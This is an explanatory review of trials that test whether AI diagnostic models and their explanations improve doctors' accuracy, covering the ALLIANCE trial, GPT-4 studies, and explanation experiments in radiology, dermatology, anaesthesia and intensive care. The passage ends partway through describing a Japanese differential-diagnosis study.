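Doctors may not diagnose better with a chatbot that outperforms them, but some models are little better than doctors to begin with. The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues released as a preprint in 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for use in diagnosis. The researchers recruited 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway. The cases came from rheumatology, but only about a quarter of the physicians specialised in it, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

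Each doctor diagnosed three written cases taken from published reports of rare diseases. One described a 61-year-old man with ringing in the ears, worsening hearing, joint pain and red eyes, who had Cogan syndrome. Half of the doctors could use the Prof. Valmed software, and the rest used conventional tools. Doctors with the software put the correct diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for doctors without it, but they averaged 94 seconds per case rather than 206.

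In Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), doctors' scores rose from 22.2% before they consulted anything to 33.3% with the AI software. A second group's scores rose from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional tools. Without the second group, the trial would have appeared to show an 11-point benefit from AI. Everett and colleagues' doctors had already used their references before turning to the AI system, so their gain is harder to attribute to looking things up.

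Working alone, Prof. Valmed also got 33.3% of its leading diagnoses right, slightly below the doctors with conventional tools. A doctor who always followed it would have saved time but been no more accurate than those colleagues. The score therefore does not support Yesil Science's interpretation that the software's capability failed to translate into better decisions by doctors.

The result might differ for other diseases, since the test had only three cases. The published reports might also have been easy to find with an ordinary web search, which would have helped the comparison group. On a more lenient measure, which counted an answer as correct if any of the doctor's three suggestions was right, software users scored 49.2% and the others 39.2%, but this difference could have been due to chance.

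A more worrying result is that the doctors' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Before using the software, they were on average 39% confident in their diagnoses and right 22% of the time. Afterwards, they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. The comparison group was also overconfident, so the software was not the only cause. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also reported signs that doctors relied on the software too much. About two thirds of the users called it trustworthy, and only 36% said that mistakes were easy to fix.

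### Doctor and model against the better of the two

The four trials used different scales, so the table is best read across each row. "Without the model" means with ordinary references.

| Trial | Model | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
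| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with custom instructions | 75% | 82% (doctor first), 85% (system first) | 87% |
| ALLIANCE | Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Doctors did clearly better with the model than without it in two of the four trials, but they didn't clearly outperform the model alone in any of them. This fits the pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

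The first GPT-4 trial is an extreme example of the second pattern. The treatment trial and Everett and colleagues' trial are milder examples, since their assisted doctors performed nearly as well as the model. On an optimistic reading, better design removed most of the loss, though matching the model would still only be augmentation.

Many people in medicine had expected more from combining doctors with models. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that such results contradict the "fundamental theorem of informatics", the principle that a human and a computer do better together. Jonathan Chen, a senior author of both Goh trials, had argued for years that the combination would beat either alone. He now thinks researchers need to ask more carefully what each is good at, as quoted in Cohen's *Chatbots outperform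 doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

### The dispute over leaving the doctor out

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued in JAMA in August 2026 that a hospital might do better to leave the doctor out if adding her lowers the score. Their opinion article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, draws on other people's studies. Advisory Board (2026) identifies two of the co-authors as the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, chief executive of Curai Health.

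They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work without a doctor by 2030. Their most contentious claim, quoted in Physicians Practice (2026), is that keeping humans in place to correct AI errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". epocrates quotes a more cautious conclusion, that better care from AI alone "seems probable" in the near future.

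A made-up example shows how a doctor's supervision could do harm. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the doctor overrules it in 20. She corrects eight of its mistakes but replaces twelve right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 86 cases right, four fewer than the model alone, even though she caught most of its mistakes. She has to be more selective as the model improves. If it were right in 98 cases, she could correct at most two mistakes, and three mistaken corrections would be enough to make the pair worse than the model alone.

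The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, rejects the conclusion. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA's new framework for working with AI keeps doctors at the centre of care and names human connection and clinical judgement among their lasting responsibilities. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, said doctors have to be in the loop and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. According to Advisory Board, both the AMA and the American College of Physicians want AI to keep a "supportive role".

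Whyte's reply is partly about what medicine is, which an experiment cannot settle, but the claim about supervision is easier to check. Assisted doctors did much worse than the model in only the first of the four trials. The differences in the other three were small enough to be chance, although those trials were too small to rule out a modest loss. The evidence that doctors make a good model worse is therefore weaker than the article's wording suggests, at least when they have a system designed for the purpose, and the evidence that they make it better is even weaker.

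Supervising doctors are there partly to catch dangerous mistakes, and average scores don't measure how well they do that. In the made-up example, each of the eight corrected mistakes counts the same as each of the twelve new ones, but one of the eight might have been a missed heart attack. The treatment trial did not deduct points for dangerous answers. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji bases his case for caution on medicine's decades of work on improving quality. He recalls the standard framework for measuring quality, which covers the structure of care, its process and its outcomes for patients. Of these three, a score on a written case gives evidence about process at most.

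### Newer models and real patients

All four trials used written cases, in which someone had already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and decided which results to include. Everett and colleagues point out that their trial left out these steps, which are central to diagnosis. They add that language models often train on texts that include tidy case descriptions, which may give the models an advantage they would lose with a real patient.

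The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has since replaced it several times. It has also updated GPT-4 under the same name without announcing the changes. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* found that the model's answers to practice questions for the British medical licensing exam improved significantly over 18 months. The GPT-4 that Everett and colleagues used may therefore have differed from the one in Goh and colleagues' trials a year earlier.

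Parsons, one of Goh's co-authors, reports in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* that a newer OpenAI model, o1, first released in 2024, correctly diagnosed 78% of a set of complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study behind this figure, published in 2026, also tested o1 on the records of real emergency-room patients. Two senior doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model and which from physicians, and the results favoured the model (Fortune, 2026). *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) reports that a Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation.

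The emergency-room records are closer to ordinary practice than an edited case is, because they contain what staff wrote about a patient. But the study compared doctors with a model, so it doesn't show how well doctors would have done with the model's help. It also tested diagnosis from a chart. In live care, a doctor's suspicions guide her next question, and a model's suggestion could change what she asks and which tests she orders. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) presents the results as grounds for clinical testing.

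Such testing would need to track what happens to patients as well as whether the diagnosis was right. Faster answers, like those in ALLIANCE, might give doctors more time to examine patients or let a confident mistake through sooner. Fortune reports that an AI system in Utah already prescribes medicines without a physician involved, and some physicians have warned that this could put patients at risk.

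## Do explanations add accuracy beyond the answer itself?

In one study, 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% on their own, 87.7% when they also saw an AI model's answer, and 88.5% when the answer came with an explanation. Explained advice therefore raised scores by 6 points, of which the answer alone accounted for 5.2 and the explanation for 0.8.

To show whether explanations add accuracy beyond the answer, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the same recommendations without the reasons, as in a test of learning. Comparing explained advice with no AI cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of the answers. The GPT-4 trials had this limit, because doctors who used the chatbot could read its reasons along with its answers, and no group saw the answers alone. Comparing two kinds of explanation is useful, but it does not show whether either is better than a plain answer. All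 these experiments measure doctors' accuracy while they have the AI's help, so any gain is a tool effect.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases online in late 2025. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a few sentences about a patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type in a diagnosis, and only fully correct answers counted.

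The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output that GPT-4 had produced from the same text and images, with any mistakes left in. One saw a single diagnosis, another a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third a single diagnosis with a chain-of-thought explanation.

| What the group saw | Radiologists | GPT-4 correct | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
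|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | | | |
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain-of-thought explanation | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Most entries in the last two columns are ranges because the researchers calculated agreement separately for outputs with sound explanations and outputs with faulty ones. For the ranked list, they counted agreement with the first diagnosis.

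Only the chain-of-thought group clearly outperformed the radiologists without AI. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a single diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2), or about one and a half more cases out of 20. The single diagnosis came in an output of about 63 words, which sometimes included a brief rationale or repeated the case description. The chain-of-thought explanations averaged 189 words, so the experiment compares a full explanation with little or no explanation.

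Extra text did not help by itself. The ranked lists were the longest outputs, at 209 words, and gave the smallest gain. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, and radiologists often accepted it anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may look like a complete set, so the doctor stops thinking of others. This could explain the errors in the four cases where the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. In the other three, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, but doctors still chose the first.

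The agreement figures may overstate GPT-4's influence, because a radiologist who gave the same wrong answer might have made that mistake anyway. The groups also saw different wrong answers, and some may have been more tempting than others.

### Better reasons or better answers?

GPT-4 was right on 16 cases when it wrote out its steps and on 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. A radiologist who copied every answer would have scored 5 points higher in the chain-of-thought group without reading any of the reasoning. Researchers first developed chain-of-thought prompting to improve models' answers, so it is hard to add this kind of explanation without also changing the answers.

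Spitzer and colleagues regard the difference as realistic, since a hospital that asks its model for step-by-step reasons would also get the better answers. That is a good argument if the hospital is choosing which output to show its doctors, but it does not establish that reading the reasons helped them.

The researchers tried several ways to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the answers. After they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, radiologists in the chain-of-thought group still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer as those in the single-diagnosis group (interval 1.1 to 2.5). This suggests that the model's better answers do not account for the whole gain.

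A stricter test kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every group or wrong in every group. On those cases, the chain-of-thought explanation had no significant effect. The sentence reporting the scores contradicts itself, but its percentages fit the group sizes if eight cases remained. On that reading, the chain-of-thought group was about 94% correct, compared with 90% for the group given a single diagnosis and 78% for the group without AI, so the cases were fairly easy and the explanations had little room to help. The researchers also point out that the test discards the cases in which the model's help mattered most. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from the explanations.

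Other adjustments weakened the result too. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar differences, the advantage over a single diagnosis was no longer statistically significant. When they instead adjusted for the time taken and the length of the outputs and answers, the advantage shrank from 7.2 to 2.5 points. That adjustment may overcorrect, because reading an explanation takes time, and that time could be how it helps.

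Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who read its reasoning agreed with it 30% of the time, and those who saw a single diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time. Those who read the reasoning agreed more often with correct answers, which can raise accuracy even if they catch no more mistakes. They agreed with correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation contained errors and 91% of the time when it did not. They may have recognised these diagnoses from the images, but there is no evidence here that they checked the reasoning.

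Only four of the chain-of-thought answers were wrong, so a different set of cases could change this comparison. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who read its reasoning. The radiologists rated the three kinds of output as about equally helpful, so nobody could have told from their ratings which group did best.

### Primary care doctors and photographs of skin

A cleaner way to test explanations is to fix the recommendation before adding the reasons. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, with 153 primary care physicians who averaged six years in practice. An image model chose the recommended diagnosis in advance, so the kind of explanation could not affect it. The figures here come from the preprint; *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

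Each physician looked at 12 photographs of skin and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself) or a lymphoma of the skin. The researchers randomly gave each physician one of four kinds of assistance:

- the model's diagnosis and its confidence, with no reasons
- the same with a heat map, made with Grad-CAM
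- the same with three similar photographs, all labelled with the diagnosis the model had chosen
- the same with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images.

The image model made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave its conclusion to GPT-4V and asked it to explain that conclusion from the photograph, even when the conclusion was wrong. GPT-4V's text was therefore a justification that could not show how the image model had reached its answer. The similar photographs were also one-sided, because the system retrieved only examples with the predicted label.

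Without AI, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for 11.5% of the photographs. With AI, that figure rose by about 21 percentage points. The diagnosis alone helped most, adding 25.8 points, and the written explanation helped least, adding 17.7. Heat maps and similar photographs fell in between.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) news article by Zewe, summarizes these results by saying that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". The ranking is correct, but the 8.1-point gap between the plain diagnosis and the written explanation was not statistically significant. The interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better. Each kind of assistance had only about 38 physicians, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.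 It gives no support to the idea that reasons made the physicians more accurate, but it does not show that reasons made them less accurate.

The physicians could have gained more from the model than they did. The researchers had selected the photographs so that the model was right about 79% of the time, but with its help the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for only about a third of the photographs. They included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, compared with 16% without AI. Many seem to have added the model's suggestion to their list but kept their own diagnosis first.

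The 21-point gain applies to photographs on which the model was much more reliable than usual. Its average success rate on its test images of the four main conditions was only 48%, so users would have had more reason for caution in ordinary use.

Written explanations may have helped the physicians judge when their own diagnoses were right. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with a written explanation (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are uncertain can ask for a biopsy or refer the patient. Because this comparison is with no AI, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanation. There is more direct evidence from cases where the model was wrong, in which confidence matched accuracy better with written explanations than with the other kinds of assistance.

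### Why lay people responded differently

Xu and colleagues also gave 623 people without medical training the simpler task of telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the model was right on 10 of them. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of assistance.

| Assistance | All photographs | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
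|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped lay people most when the model was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. They seem to have followed the model more often whatever its answer, and they were more accurate overall because it was right five times as often as it was wrong. The written explanation's overall advantage over the plain diagnosis was 2.9 points, which could have been chance. There is somewhat stronger evidence that it made people's accuracy depend more on whether the model was right.

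Compared with the plain diagnosis, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 6.5 points on those it got wrong. By a rough calculation, the two effects cancel out when the model is right about 58% of the time. Below that level, lay people would do better with the plain diagnosis, assuming they responded to a worse model in the same way. Whether a trial finds explanations helpful or harmful could therefore depend on how accurate its model is.

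The quality of the explanations made little difference to how much lay people trusted them. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how well it supported a diagnosis. Even when the model was right but its explanation was poor, people gained 11.7 points more from written text than from a heat map. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent account is easier to accept than a heat map that the reader has to interpret. Written text may also change what the reader sees. Someone told that a mole has an irregular border may look again at an ambiguous edge and decide that it is irregular.

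### Were the physicians really better at resisting mistakes?

Wrong recommendations had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of assistance they had. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient and attribute this to their medical knowledge. On this view, physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion.

Another possible explanation is the difficulty of the task. Lay people started at about 70%, so bad advice could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. The physicians had a much harder task and started at 11.5%, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway is no less accurate after copying the model's wrong answer, although she may now believe it more firmly.

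The researchers gave 320 medical students the same photographs they had given the physicians. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. More of them also counted as "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only on photographs the model had got right. After adjustment for other differences, the gap between students and physicians was about 7 percentage points.

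That measure of deference also depends on skill. The model was wrong on only two or three of each person's 12 photographs. A physician who ignored it and diagnosed one photograph in nine correctly would have roughly a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing all of those two or three, and would then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people performed worse before they saw any AI advice. They may have followed the model because they were less sure of themselves, but less skilled people were also more likely to be counted as deferential even if they ignored it.

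### Does it help to answer before seeing the reasons?

In half of the conditions in Xu and colleagues' experiment, people gave their own diagnosis before they saw the model's output. In the others, they saw the output at once, then had to reconsider after it was hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both. Physicians who answered first were 2 points more accurate, with an interval from 5 points less accurate to 9 points more accurate. Everett and colleagues' trial of a custom GPT-4 system also found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders.

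Seeing the model's answer first seemed to make physicians more deferential, particularly when it came with a written explanation. Among physicians who saw both first, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher than among those who answered first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university department, presents this as a weakness in how physicians guard against bad advice. But the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

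Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. This is sensible because it preserves a record of the doctor's independent judgment, but the experiment does not show that it makes the final diagnosis more accurate.

### Dermatologists and a second look

The clearest positive result in skin cancer comes from an eye-tracking experiment in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76 dermatologists each judged 16 magnified skin images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They judged the images with a model's diagnosis, then the same images again with the diagnosis and an explanation.

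The explanations used terms that dermatologists use. The researchers had trained the model partly on images that dermatologists had annotated with the visual signs of melanoma. For each new image, the model named a sign it had detected and marked the region. A dermatologist could then check that region for the sign, which is harder with a heat map that only marks an area as important.

Dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with an explanation as well. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an additional image judged correctly per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

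The main weakness is that everyone saw the explanations second. No group saw the diagnosis without explanations twice, so the gain includes any improvement from simply looking at the images again. Chanda and colleagues accept that the first reading may have affected the second, but cite studies of radiology images showing that doctors are poor at recognising images they have seen before. Even so, practice at the task itself could have improved the second reading, and the gain is small enough that a little practice could account for much of it.

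The result was also less certain in the better-controlled part of the study. Most participants used an ordinary webcam to track their eyes, and their balanced accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. Another 25 used a dedicated eye tracker in a more controlled setting, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which could have been chance in such a small group.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and trust in the system, but did not find a significant gain in accuracy. Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons for the different result. The earlier model was less accurate and showed all its explanations, including low-confidence ones, while the newer model showed only its highest-confidence explanation. The earlier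 participants also had to rate their confidence and trust as they went along. Any of these differences could matter, but nobody has tested them separately.

Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists looked more closely at images when they disagreed with the model, even without explanations. With only the diagnosis, their eyes stopped an average of 14.2 times per image when they agreed and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, which gave them more to look at, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7. On images the model had got wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

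Dermatologists also disagreed with the model slightly less often when they saw explanations. In the cases with usable eye-tracking data, they differed from it 109 times out of 753 with the plain diagnosis and 95 times with the explanation. The model was usually right (its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on test images), so following it a little more often would raise accuracy even if the dermatologists got no better at recognising its mistakes.

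### X-rays and breast cancer

Studies of other kinds of images have also had mixed results. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians written advice about chest X-rays, with or without a mark on the image showing where the problem was. They labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. Physicians were most accurate with marked advice labelled as coming from an AI, and those who were not radiologists benefited most. But all of the advice was correct, so anything that made physicians more willing to accept it would have raised their scores. The study therefore can't show whether they judged the X-rays better or just trusted the advice more.

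*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI model's diagnosis to 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One marked the relevant part of the patient's own image, and the other showed an example of the disease from another patient. No group received the diagnosis without an explanation. When the advice was correct, physicians got 92.8% right with the marked image and 85.3% with the example. When it was wrong, they got 23.6% right with the marked image and 26.1% with the example.

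A mark on the image may simply be quicker to use. When the image was marked, the physicians spent less time considering the advice and accepted it more readily, whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate one kind of explanation as more useful than the other, much like the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

Rezaeian and colleagues (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a model's advice on breast cancer (*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy in Breast Cancer*). More explanation did not consistently improve the clinicians' trust or accuracy. With so few participants, the study could detect only large effects, but it is a counterexample to the assumption that a fuller explanation is always better.

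These experiments offer little support for heat maps, even though they are common in the imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians who saw a heat map did no better than those who saw only a diagnosis. Results were more encouraging for explanations that name a clinical sign or mark a specific finding, which a doctor can check directly.

### Who benefits most?

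People with less expertise might gain more from an explanation because they have more to learn from it. Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study fits this idea. So do Xu and colleagues' results, in which written explanations helped lay people most and physicians least. But these two groups did different tasks with different models, so they differed in more than expertise.

Comparisons among specialists show a weaker pattern or none. Chanda and colleagues found no relation between dermatologists' years of experience and their gain from explanations. Their earlier study found larger gains among more experienced dermatologists, but it defined experience by how often they used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that produces images of the skin. Years of experience may be a poor measure of skill at diagnosing from these images.

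In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists still benefited from AI on cases from their own specialty. They scored 13 points higher with the chain-of-thought explanation than without AI, and 8 points higher with a single diagnosis, although the smaller gain narrowly missed statistical significance. The model was more accurate than even these specialists. A doctor's benefit from an explanation may therefore depend less on her years of training than on how her accuracy compares with the model's. When the model is better, any explanation that persuades her to follow it will usually raise her score.

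## Does a list of factors change what doctors decide?

A list of factors gives a doctor reasons for a diagnosis the AI model has already given, and can change how much she believes it. A list of possible diagnoses can instead remind her of one she had not thought of. For a patient who is short of breath, that list might include a blood clot, pneumonia and heart failure.

Most experiments with explanations of this sort are small. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) collected 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations in clinical decision software, and these studies typically involved only a few clinicians.

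### Low oxygen during surgery

Patients under general anaesthetic can suddenly run short of oxygen in the blood (hypoxaemia), and a standard monitor shows the drop only as it happens. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a model that estimates the risk before an operation and, during it, the risk over the next five minutes. The team, which included Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, built and tested the model with the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. The figures here come from the preprint; *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final paper in October 2018.

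In one example, the patient's odds of hypoxaemia were 2.4 times the usual. The screen showed that a high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air in each breath by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and all other factors together by 1.2. An anaesthetist can adjust the patient's breathing during the operation, but not their weight.

Five anaesthetists tested the system on recorded data from past operations. They estimated the risk of hypoxaemia 198 times from the information available before surgery and 523 times during it. About half the time, they also saw Prescience's estimate and the factors behind it. The researchers compared the anaesthetists' estimates with what had happened to the patients, so the experiment measured correctness and not just agreement with the model. The score in the table is the chance that an anaesthetist gave a higher risk to a case that led to hypoxaemia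 than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Time of the estimate | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

These gains are large, but they do not show that the factors helped, because the anaesthetists always saw the factors and the risk estimate together. The anaesthetists also scored lower than Prescience. As Lundberg and colleagues point out, this means they were more likely to be wrong than right when they moved away from the model's estimate. If the factors had helped them recognise the model's mistakes, those changes should have been improvements.

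The cases may also have favoured the system. According to the University of Washington (2018), where the team worked, the researchers deliberately chose moments during surgery that would be hard to predict, such as when a patient's oxygen had been stable for ten minutes and then dropped. The team estimated that Prescience could help American anaesthetists foresee another 2.4 million episodes a year, but this assumes they currently foresee 15% of them. The anaesthetists in the experiment only estimated risk, so it did not test whether they would have prevented any episodes.

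Much of what the list showed was already familiar. Before using Prescience, four anaesthetists named the factors they considered most important, and their ranking broadly matched the model's. Some of the less familiar factors would have given them nothing to act on, even if those factors accurately described how the model made its predictions. For example, the predictions made before surgery depended heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in, probably because one was a major trauma centre with more badly injured patients.

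### Drug doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 intensive-care doctors a model's recommendations both with and without the factors behind them. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose how much fluid to give each patient over the next hour and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

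After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients, some under each of four conditions. In the first, the doctor had only the patient's record. In the second, she also saw the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. In the third, she saw the dose recommended by a model called the AI Clinician, and in the fourth, she saw that recommendation with a list of five factors. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses.

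The recommended dose clearly influenced the doctors, but adding the factors had no measurable further effect. The researchers calculated how far prescriptions moved, in either direction, from the doses doctors chose for the same patient when they saw only the patient's record. Fluid doses moved by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the recommendation alone and 85 ml when they also saw the factors. Vasopressor doses moved by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The doctors took about 80 seconds per case whatever they saw.

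These figures measure how much doctors were influenced, not whether their decisions were correct. Experts disagree about the best doses in sepsis, so the researchers had no agreed correct doses to compare against. A list of factors could have helped doctors accept good doses and reject bad ones without changing how far they moved on average, and this experiment would not have detected that benefit.

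The way the software chose the five factors may also have limited their value. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The list showed the features on which the patient was closest to her group's average, so it explained why the software had put her in that group, but not why the dose was right for people in it.

Nagendran and colleagues accept that this was a basic form of explanation, and several doctors commented that the factors did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers also suggest that doctors may already have trusted the plain recommendation as much as they were going to, or may have tired of making repeated decisions and settled early into a habit of using or ignoring the list. Doctors in training rated the explanations 2.2 out of 5 for usefulness, and senior doctors rated them 2.0. These ratings did not predict who followed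 the explained advice more closely.

### Making the list easier to accept

A fuller explanation can have more influence. Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, showed 63 surgeons and physicians six written cases with advice from a model. The advice appeared alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. The clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than in either other format. Those who accepted it more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction and to find the system easier to use.

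This supports the idea that the intensive-care doctors' list was too bare to persuade them. But Hur and colleagues measured whether clinicians accepted the model's advice, not whether their decisions were correct. The clinical explanation was also always shown with the SHAP plot, so the comparison doesn't show whether the plot contributed to the explanation's effect.

In interviews reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff liked the SHAP charts because the factors listed matched their clinical experience. One said that the top factor, a blood test, was the one they would have guessed, while another admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. The intensive-care doctors doubted factors that did not fit their understanding of the body. Doctors may therefore learn least from the lists they find most convincing.

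Experiments that did measure correctness have found little benefit, although all of them were small. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with an AI's recommended dose, and with a recommended dose and an explanation. The researchers scored each dose against an expert panel's. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

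*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate display with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians, who could click on a factor to see how it had changed over the patient's visits. As in the ALLIANCE trial, the doctors' confidence rose more than their diagnostic accuracy, which was about the same as without the system. They also found the work less demanding. Senior doctors explored the data more actively, often to challenge the model, while junior doctors used the display to organise their own analysis. The system also showed a graph of risk over time and a written recommendation from a language model, so these effects cannot be attributed to the list.

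Rearranging the reasons may not make doctors more accurate either. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose 40 lung cases each, with explanations laid out as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The layout didn't affect accuracy, but the doctors trusted the system most with highlighted text and took longest with flowcharts. However, they chose from only three diagnoses and got more than 95% of cases right even when the AI was less reliable, so a better layout could hardly have raised their scores. They also never saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

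### Ten diagnoses from a computer

A list of possible diagnoses could help for a different reason, since doctors often miss a disease because they never considered it. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 22 doctors, from interns to fully trained physicians, at a Japanese university hospital. Each read 16 case histories that an automated interviewing system had taken from real patients. Half of the doctors also saw the system's ten leading diagnoses. All the doctors had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if any of the three was right.

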